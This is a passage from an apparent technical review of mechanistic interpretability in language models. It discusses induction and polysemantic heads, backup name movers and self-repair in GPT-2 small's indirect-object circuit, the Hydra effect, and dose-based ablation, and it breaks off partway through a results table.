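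The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that researchers often mix up these definitions. They find heads by their behaviour on random tokens, then assume that the mechanism from the small model explains them. Even for the small model, that mechanism is an incomplete description, since the heads use additional paths and sometimes match more than one preceding token. Random text also removes nearly every usable pattern except repetition, so a head that does something more complicated on real text may do induction on random text instead. In GPT-2 small, two name movers (9.6 and 9.9) and two of the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit (5.5 and 6.9) all score in the top 10% on both behavioural measures, even though name movers and induction heads have different roles in the circuit.

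Some heads perform induction by matching something other than exact tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched the two words by sound but copied in the same way as an ordinary induction head. A test that looks only for repeated tokens would miss this.

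### Heads with several roles

A description can also fail because the head does several unrelated things. Janiak, cmathw and StefanHex (2023), in *Polysemantic Attention Head in a 4-Layer Transformer*, examined head 1.4 in a small model with attention layers but no MLPs. Across about 5 million attention patterns from web text and code, the head most often attended to the few most recent tokens. In other places it acted as an induction head, or attended from the indentation of one line of code to a deeper indentation earlier. Many of its patterns fitted none of these categories.

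Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts for each behaviour and, at one position at a time, made the head attend only to the start of the text. Doing this where the head was performing induction reduced the share of correct top predictions from 93% to 25%. The share fell from 100% to 4% for indentation and from 100% to 80% for attention to recent tokens. Changing the head's attention at other positions made little difference. The model therefore uses all three patterns, and a researcher who had tested only one kind of prompt would have described the head wrongly or incompletely.

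Luger and colleagues studied an attention head in a larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had shown that this head helps keep track of the width of a line of text. They found that it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at. The description of the year behaviour still needed correcting, because when they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

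Another head in that model, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, seemed to find whatever content the model was about to repeat. None of the examples on which it was most active in general text were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single general role, but they are not fully convinced because they don't yet have a description precise enough to test on every example.

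Ablation is also harder to interpret when a head has several roles. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts several functions at once, so the damage shows that the head is important but not what it does. The problem is different for neurons because each can write in only one direction. If a neuron responds to unrelated things, later components need other neurons to distinguish which one was present. A head can write in many directions, so later components can in principle distinguish its roles from its output alone.

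### S2 Hacking

A whole circuit can have a description that fits its usual inputs and fails on others. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object task amounts to a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The algorithm should fail on a version of the usual sentence that has "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to", because both names then occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sentences like this, and others in which "Mary" occurs three times. They compared the full GPT-2 small with the circuit alone, for which they mean-ablated every path outside it. The figures are the average lead of the right name, in logits:

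| Occurrences in the sentence | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their method of isolating the circuit, which followed Wang and colleagues. In the original sentences, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such paths from a second "Mary". When the researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, these heads receive information about the repeated "John" but not the repeated "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then turn attention away from "John", which is always the wrong answer.

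This effect is called S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject. It is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6, which divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. The full model does not solve the longer sentences the way the isolated circuit does.

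Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuit the model uses on the new sentences. It contained all 26 heads of the original circuit, plus extra connections from the repeated "Mary". The heads mostly keep their roles, but the S-inhibition heads need a broader description, because they can turn attention away from either repeated name. The order of the names also matters. With both names repeated, the model's lead for the right answer averaged 2.83 when that name came first and 1.20 when it came second. Head 2.2 may be partly responsible, since it attends more to whichever name appears first. Neither effect follows from the rule about discarding repeated names. The descriptions of individual heads therefore fit the new sentences better than the algorithm for the whole circuit did.

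### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early claim about a single neuron came from an LSTM, a different kind of network that reads text in order and updates a set of memory units as it goes. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one to predict the text of Amazon reviews, without giving it sentiment labels. They reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit's value while the network generated text made the reviews positive or negative, depending on the value chosen, so the unit could affect the output as well as reflect the input.

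The network's units also worked very well as inputs to a separate classifier that judged the sentiment of film reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much of this performance depended on the sentiment neuron. They trained new classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. On one standard set of film reviews, the accuracies were 91.8%, 91.9% and 88.5%. On three other sets of reviews, leaving out the neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

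The LSTM's sentiment neuron was a very good indicator of sentiment by itself, but the rest of the network contained enough information to replace it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 units chosen at random, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. Each new classifier could learn to use whatever units remained, so the test measured what information was available elsewhere, not whether the LSTM relied on the neuron when it wrote reviews.

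Later work on transformers has looked for sentiment in directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern across many coordinates of the residual stream. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found such directions in Pythia-2.8b. When the model classified film reviews, removing these directions from every token and layer reduced its lead for the right answer by 71%, and its accuracy fell to 62%. Removing them only at commas reduced the lead by 18%, so the model stores part of its summary of a review at punctuation marks. A study of one neuron at the last word would miss both the direction and the information stored at earlier punctuation marks.

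*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes two units that matter far more than the others when an LSTM chooses between singular and plural verbs. In a phrase such as "the boys near the car", the network has to store the fact that "boys" is plural until it reaches the verb. Removing one of the units harmed performance only when the subject was plural, and removing the other only when it was singular. Only these removals consistently reduced the network to about chance on the harder sentences, in which a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb.

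A researcher who only recorded activity could describe both the sentiment neuron and the number units as tracking a property of the text. The recordings would not show that a classifier can easily do without the sentiment neuron, or that the LSTM depends on the number units for its hardest sentences. Weights have the same limitation. In GPT-2 small, both the name movers and their backups have weights that copy names, and one head's weights don't determine how much the model's answer depends on that head. The heads' direct effects show how much each contributed on a particular run, but not what the other heads would have done without it.

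## Evidence from removing one component

Ablation directly tests how a network behaves without a component. The reasoning is that if removing the component makes the behaviour worse, the component was contributing to it, and if the behaviour stays the same, the component was not.

If removing a component damages a behaviour, the component probably contributes to it, although an ablation can also do harm that has nothing to do with the component's job. Concluding that a component does little because its removal causes little damage depends on the subtractivity assumption, that the rest of the system works as before. On that assumption, removing a head should reduce performance by at least the head's direct effect, because later components that relied on its output may get worse too. The loss is often much smaller because other components compensate for the missing head, which is called self-repair,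 so a small loss does not show that the head did little.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

Researchers first ran into this problem in the indirect-object task. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. They then looked for the heads that affect this lead directly, using a method they called path patching:

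1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with the same structure but three unrelated names. Save the outputs of all heads in both runs.
2. Run the model on the original sentence again. Replace one head's output with its output from the other sentence, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Measure how much the lead changes.

This patching holds the other heads fixed, so they cannot compensate. Patching the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, lowered the lead most. Their weights are also consistent with that label. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

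Wang and colleagues then traced which heads the name movers depend on, which heads those depend on, and so on. The circuit they arrived at has these classes:

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
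| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

The abstract listed by ICLR for Wang and colleagues' paper gives 28 heads in seven classes, but the paper's text gives 26, and its appendix lists 26.

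Most classes contain several heads with similar jobs, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once, and the lead fell by only about 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model to see which heads now produced the lead. The backup name movers are the eight heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a selection they call arbitrary.

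Four of these eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and write much as the name movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot have responded to the ablation, because they are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third. Their input and output are therefore the same with or without the name movers. Only a head in a later layer can compensate for the loss of a name mover, as head 10.6 does for those in layer 9. In the intact model, head 10.6 already attends to "Mary" but adds only 0.07 to the lead, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that this rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed.

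New copying accounts for only part of the recovery. The negative name movers also lowered the score of "Mary" less after the ablation, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. The 5% figure therefore reflects both effects.

The result does not weaken the claim that the name movers do the copying on an ordinary run, because that claim is based on the path patching.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

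### Completeness

An account of a circuit can leave out the backups and still look correct. Wang and colleagues' first criterion, faithfulness, compares the average lead of the isolated circuit with that of the whole model. Their circuit came within 0.46 logits of the model, or 87% of its performance. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 logits, so they needed another criterion to detect the omission.

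They therefore added a criterion of completeness, under which the circuit and the model should stay alike under every further removal. Let M be the model, C the circuit, K any set of components in the circuit, and F the average lead. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

and it should be small for every choice of K. Suppose a circuit includes the name movers but no backups, and K is the set of name movers. Removing K might reduce the circuit's lead to 0.2, because nothing is left to copy "Mary", while the model's lead is still 3.4. The score is then 3.2, which exposes the omission.

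A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. They then searched for subsets with high scores by building K one head at a time, each time adding whichever of a few random candidates gave the highest score. The scores reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original lead. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The high scores show that the circuit is incomplete, but Wang and colleagues could not interpret such mixtures, so they do not know what is missing. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search, but it also failed the easier tests that the full circuit passed.

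A further criterion, minimality, requires each head in the circuit to make a difference after some set of other heads has been removed. Backup heads can qualify only because the criterion allows those other removals, so a head's measured importance depends on which other heads are missing. The difference may be tiny. With the name movers and negative name movers already gone, removing head 9.0 lowered the isolated circuit's lead from 0.45 to 0.41. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the lead from 1.91 to 2.11.

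Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why searches based on removal tend to miss backups. Suppose component B works if either A₁ or A₂ supplies its input, an arrangement they call an OR gate. A search that removes connections one at a time discards A₁, because B still works without it, but then keeps A₂, because B fails once both are gone. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but contains only one of the two routes, and which one can depend on the order of the tests. Methods that estimate each connection's effect separately in the intact network may miss both routes.

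Chen and colleagues also consider small samples of K unreliable. They prefer to remove the whole circuit and check whether the rest of the model fails at the task. This test would reveal a backup outside the circuit, but a circuit can pass just because it includes one part the task requires, no matter what else it omits.

All these scores depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared the procedures of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Their 87% faithfulness score therefore describes the circuit under that test.

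### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Its developers had trained it without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. Dropout might still strengthen the effect in models trained with it.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every layer on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and measured all the direct effects again.

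In one example, ablating the attention half of layer 18 made the attention half of layer 20 contribute substantially more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows severed heads. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

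A toy model shows why an ablation alone cannot tell these cases apart. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is one component's contribution, u is its normal value, and f is the response of later components. Then y can stay constant in two ways:

- In erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0.
- In self-repair, f is 0 when x = u, and f = u when x is missing, so y is always u.

Ablating x has no effect on y under either erasure or self-repair. With erasure, x never reached the output, but with self-repair, it supplied the whole output until something else replaced it. A researcher can tell the two apart by measuring f before and after the ablation.

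In the real model, compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer there with a direct effect of 2 would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6. By layer 23 of 32, the response came almost entirely from the MLP layers. The size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response at that layer, which measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. Early layers did not follow this pattern, because nearly all of their effect was indirect.

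A layer contains many heads, so these results do not show that any single head has a backup. They also do not show whether the later attention layer replaced only the lost contribution to the logits or also the information that the ablated layer normally supplies to later layers.

It is puzzling that a model would be robust to damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

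### Self-repair of individual heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token when they ablate the head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's own direct effect on the token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation reduces this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

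Rushing and Nanda applied this measure to models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, in most cases on a million tokens of text. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in all three families.

The amount of self-repair varied widely, even for a single head. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had significant direct effects, but these had no clear relation to how much the logit changed after the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

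The formula covers only direct effects. An S-inhibition head mainly changes where other heads attend, so the formula would miss most of its effect and any compensation for the loss of that effect.

### Normalization

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no head or MLP layer comes afterwards to respond. The cause is the rescaling step before the model computes its logits. This step divides the final vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter and reduces S to a smaller number, S′. Dividing by S′ then enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds,

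Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 after the ablation. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head. The rescaling multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so by itself it cannot change which token has the highest logit.

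The type of ablation also affects how often S falls. Among the tokens where head 11.2 in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, resample ablation of the head reduced S on 91%, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. Researchers can remove this source of repair by holding S at its original value during the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. If the direct effect were 0.5 and the self-repair 0.3, normalization would account for 0.15, or half of the self-repair. They regard the figure as a rough indication because they had to keep a few extreme ratios from dominating the average. They did this by using only the tokens with the largest direct effects and counting values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that, on a different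 task, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

### Anti-erasure

Suppose a component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds to P by adding −0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. When a researcher ablates P, N has nothing left to respond to, so its −0.7x disappears as well. The logit falls by only 0.3x although P's direct effect was x, which gives a self-repair of

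−0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. N is a counterweight, a component that opposes another in the undisturbed network and opposes it less when the other is weakened. Unlike a backup, it never performs P's function. The copy-suppression head 10.7 is a counterweight to the name movers in the indirect-object task.

The distinction affects which measurement a researcher should trust. With a counterweight, the loss of 0.3x correctly describes what P adds to the answer once N's response is included, and the direct effect of x overstates it. With a backup, P did supply x on the ordinary run, and the ablation result understates that contribution. A gap between the two measurements does not by itself show which case applies.

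Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most. On these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the compensation had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. When they ablated a head in Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest compensating effect, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, offset 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

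However, the neurons responsible differed between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that partly cancelled out, so no single neuron can be named as the one that compensates for this head. Opposition between components may be common, since *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that adjacent layers make opposing contributions on average. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that what looks like self-repair is the release of opposition that existed before the component was removed.

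### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative account of why another head should start copying a name, which a relaxing counterweight does not explain. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves on a provisional guess at the next token. Suppose the early layers write a signal indicating that the model needs to copy a name. The first head that can do so copies it and writes a second signal, which marks the task as complete. Later heads with the same ability then remain inactive. Philosophers would call this preemption. If a researcher ablates the first head, the completion signal is missing, so a later head would respond to the original signal and copy the name, without the network needing a special mechanism for handling damage.

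Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, even though they mostly do not in the indirect-object sentences. They therefore have normal uses and seem redundant only on this narrow task. Wang and colleagues had earlier suggested that training is unlikely to favour exact duplicates, but that components can seem redundant on a small subset of the training text.

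In another experiment, the backup heads began to copy names when they were given the vectors that the name movers normally receive. This fits the hypothesis, but the intervention amounts to removing every head and MLP layer in between, so it does not show what normally keeps the backup heads inactive.

Rushing and Nanda also fed a head's own output back into its input. When they tripled the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium and fed it back, the head's direct effect fell, as expected if the output signals that the task is complete. But the direct effects of some other heads rose, and some heads showed a mixture of both.

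There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. Some circuits, such as the one containing the S-inhibition heads, also require components to act in a particular order, and it is hard to see how successive layers could each repeat the whole procedure. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others may be too complex or demanding for several heads to repeat. The hypothesis therefore fits the last step of the indirect-object task, copying the name, better than the steps before it.

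### Detecting large effects despite repair

Self-repair makes it harder to measure a component's importance, but researchers can often still find the important components. On ordinary text the repair is usually incomplete, and a few components have much larger effects than the rest. Suppose three heads have direct effects of 2, 0.5 and 0.01, and a researcher keeps any head whose removal has a measured effect of at least 0.1. If self-repair offsets 70% of each effect, the measured effects are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.003, so the researcher still keeps the first two heads and discards the third. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit requires only deciding which components to keep, not measuring each effect exactly.

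Unequal self-repair is a bigger problem because it can reverse which head seems more important. If self-repair offsets 95% of the first head's effect and none of the second's, removing each head causes a loss of 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first head has four times the direct effect, but its loss is a fifth as large and only just reaches the threshold. Self-repair can also be almost complete on narrow sets of prompts, as it was for the three name movers.

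The amount of repair can also depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took Pythia models of different sizes and removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits on the indirect-object task. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss, but the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. Heads that seem dispensable in a small model may therefore have counterparts in a larger model that cause clear damage when removed.

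## Evidence from removing components together or by degrees

Ablating heads one at a time shows what each contributes while all the others are in place. Two studies from 2026 use different interventions and disagree about what backup components are. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes a group of heads and then each remaining head in turn, and treats backups as dormant parts that become active once the group is removed. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weaken a component's signal, and argue that the apparent backups were already counteracting that component in the intact network.

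### Growth in the ablation effect

Conditional co-ablation starts from a primary set that the researcher chooses, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Every other head is a possible backup, and each gets a score in three steps:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary set, then remove the candidate too, and measure how much this further removal changes the output.
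3. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 2.

Let z be the intact model's logits, z_u the logits without candidate u, z_S the logits without the primary set, and z_Su the logits without either. The score is

size(z_S − z_Su) − size(z − z_u).

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 40%, and removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 when the name movers have also been removed. The weighted average change is −0.6, so the size is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If removing the same head lowers "Mary" by only 0.1 when the name movers are present, the size is 0.0024. The head's score is the difference, about 0.238. A head whose removal lowers "Mary" by 1 in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The calculation does not take into account which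 name is correct.

Removing heads together can reveal much more than removing them separately. On the sentence template in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name led by 2.57 logits on average. Removing the three name movers lowered the lead by 0.28, and removing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the drops from removing each head on its own.

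### A backup that looks irrelevant

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some measurements of an intact network cannot distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. The proof constructs a network in which the score of the answer is

base + w[q + (1 − q)b].

The variable q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is removed. The backup's activity, b, is normally 1 and drops to 0 when the backup is ablated. A third component, n, also has an activity of 1, but nothing depends on it.

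While the primary component is present, q is 1 and the score is base + w, whatever the value of b. Ablating either the backup or n therefore changes nothing. Small changes in their activity don't affect the score either, so gradient-based methods can't distinguish them. When the primary component is removed, the score becomes base + wb, so the backup supplies all of w and n still has no effect.

The proof covers only a component's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Other measurements of the intact network can help identify likely backups. In GPT-2 small, the known backups put an average of 19% of their attention on "Mary" from the end of the sentence, compared with 3% for other heads. Their outputs also tend to be large on the same prompts as the name movers' outputs. However, these measurements do not show that a head would take over if the name movers were removed.

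### Finding the known backups

The researchers used the co-ablation score to rank the 141 heads other than the name movers, and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They measured each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would average 0.5. The co-ablation score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard importance scores they computed on the intact model. Ranking heads by their importance after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their importance in the intact model, reached 0.758, so most of the improvement came from the subtraction.

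Only eight of the 141 heads were known backups, so the top of the ranking still contained many errors despite an AUC of 0.941. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups, as were about six of the top 20.

The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore made a second list using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attended to "Mary" and had weights suited to copying names, but contributed little to the answer. This gave five heads, three of which were among the known backups. The co-ablation score recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ordinary single ablation.

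The growth also depended on which heads were removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the change they made to the output and their average depth. With each of these as the primary set, the AUC for the known backups averaged only 0.40, so damage of the same size elsewhere in the network does not identify the same heads.

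A head can score high even if its own output did not grow, because removing it can matter more when fewer other heads do the same work. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the loss of the name movers, yet a variant of the score that divides the two sizes instead of subtracting them ranked all eight known backups, including these two, in its top 20.

### Freezing the backups

A component might change after an ablation without that change helping the behaviour. The freezing test checks this by preventing the change:

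1. Run the intact model and save the outputs of the suspected backups.
2. Remove the name movers and let the rest of the network respond. The average lead is now 2.29.
3. Repeat the removal, but hold the suspected backups at their saved outputs, and measure how much further the lead falls.

Freezing the eight known backups lowered the lead by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. Freezing the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight. The random sets varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

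The test shows that the change in these heads helps to preserve the answer, but not what kind of change it is. If a head contributes −1 to the lead in the intact model and 0 after the name movers are gone, freezing it at −1 lowers the lead just as much as freezing a backup that would have risen from 0 to 1. The results contain a hint of this problem. When the researchers ranked heads by how much their direct effect on the lead rose, the top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, which suppresses copying. Freezing that set lowered the lead by 1.62 logits, far more than freezing the known backups did.

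### Completing a circuit

The researchers also asked whether the high-scoring heads filled the gap in an account of the task that left out the backups. For this they adapted Wang and colleagues' completeness test. If r is the drop in the lead after the removal of the name movers, the incompleteness of a circuit is

|r(whole model) − r(circuit)|.

The initial circuit, which had no backups, scored 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores reduced this to 0.24, whereas adding random heads gave about 0.50. The circuit with the eight known backups scored 0.30.

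But a set of heads can give the right total even if they are the wrong heads. Choosing heads only by their importance after the removal reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of the top eight heads was a known backup. The researchers also removed the name movers together with either the high-scoring heads or random ones, and compared each result with removing the name movers and the known backups. The lead differed by an average of 0.99 logits for the high-scoring heads and 1.24 for the random ones, so by this measure the match was only moderately better than chance.

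The evidence from other models is broader but weaker on the question of dormant backups. In eight models from six families, the researchers removed four induction heads together with the ten other heads that scored highest, then tested how well the model continued a repeated random sequence. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads. However, one gradient-based ranking of heads in the intact models did about as well on average. The test measures total damage, so the ten heads could have been important even before the induction heads were removed.

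### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues object that an ordinary ablation gives only one point on what may be a smooth curve. Their alternative uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers. For example, one prompt might ask whether it is true that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the other whether it is true that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If a neuron has activity a₁ on the prompt being tested and a₂ on its partner, they set the neuron to

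a(λ) = (a₁ + a₂)/2 + λ(a₁ − a₂)/2.

The dose, λ, sets the neuron's activity. At λ = 1 the activity is normal, at λ = 0 it is the same on both prompts, and at λ = −1 it is what it would normally be on the partner prompt.

Suppose the neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. When the model reads the true statement, doses of 1, ½, 0 and −1 correspond to activities of 6, 5, 4 and 2. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, which is a dose of −2. This not only removes the signal for "true" but also pushes the neuron well past the value that normally goes with "false". On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the correct signal.

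Mean ablation comes closer to λ = 0 on average, but it can also land far from 0 when a neuron's activity hardly differs between the two prompts. In the true/false experiments, it sometimes gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements tends to give doses near 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer. Two studies can therefore remove the same component and find different amounts of compensation.

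### The truth-verdict neurons

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The behaviour was answering "true" or "false" to a factual statement, and they kept only the pairs for which the model got both answers right. A single neuron had a large effect on the verdict in Llama, and two neurons did in each of the other models.

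Swapping these neurons to their values on the partner statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the correct answer's lead. In Llama, for example, the combined lead on the true and false statements fell from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. That is a large effect for one neuron among hundreds of thousands, but the swap both removes the correct signal and inserts the wrong one. If the lead changes in proportion to the neuron's activation, removing the signal alone would reduce the lead by only about half as much. The combined lead also stayed positive in all four models after the swap, so these neurons are major contributors to the verdict but not the whole mechanism for it.

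### A straight-line response

The researchers then looked for components in later layers that responded to the truth-verdict neurons. They used the weights to choose candidates that raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. Some candidates were neurons and others were directions in the output of a head or an MLP layer.

To measure a candidate's contribution at a given dose, they kept the truth-verdict neurons at that dose and gave the candidate the value it takes on the partner statement under the same dose. The resulting fall in the lead is the candidate's contribution, E. A negative value means that the candidate was opposing the correct verdict. Their proposed law is

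E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how strongly, and in which direction, the candidate's contribution depends on the signal from the truth-verdict neurons. The constant, *own*, is what the candidate contributes when that signal is absent. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model raises the logits of words such as "false". For this neuron, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398, so its contribution is

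- −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791 in the intact model,
- −0.393 when the signal is removed, and
- −0.393 + 0.398 = 0.005 when the signal is swapped.

The neuron initially opposes the correct verdict but ends up having almost no effect on it, a pattern Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

Of the 81 candidates that the truth-verdict neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, but the proportions may not hold for other components because the candidates were not a random sample. The 68 were also selected by slope alone, so their inclusion does not confirm that each relationship is a straight line.

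Better evidence for the line comes from doses not used to fit it. The researchers fitted each line to the responses at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. A slightly curved line had smaller errors, and beyond −1 the response usually levelled off, so the straight line is a good approximation within the normal range of activity.

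Components tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned more closely with the truth-verdict neurons' output, although the alignment did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative. The base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed the same kind of response.

### The indirect-object heads

The same researchers applied their method to GPT-2 small. They dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9, using pairs of sentences in which the two names change places, and measured ten heads in the two layers that follow:

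| Head | Role | Slope γ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Follows the law |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Follows the law |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Follows the law |
| 11.6 | Disputed | −0.058 | Follows the law |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Follows the law |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | Curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Follows the law |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Follows the law |
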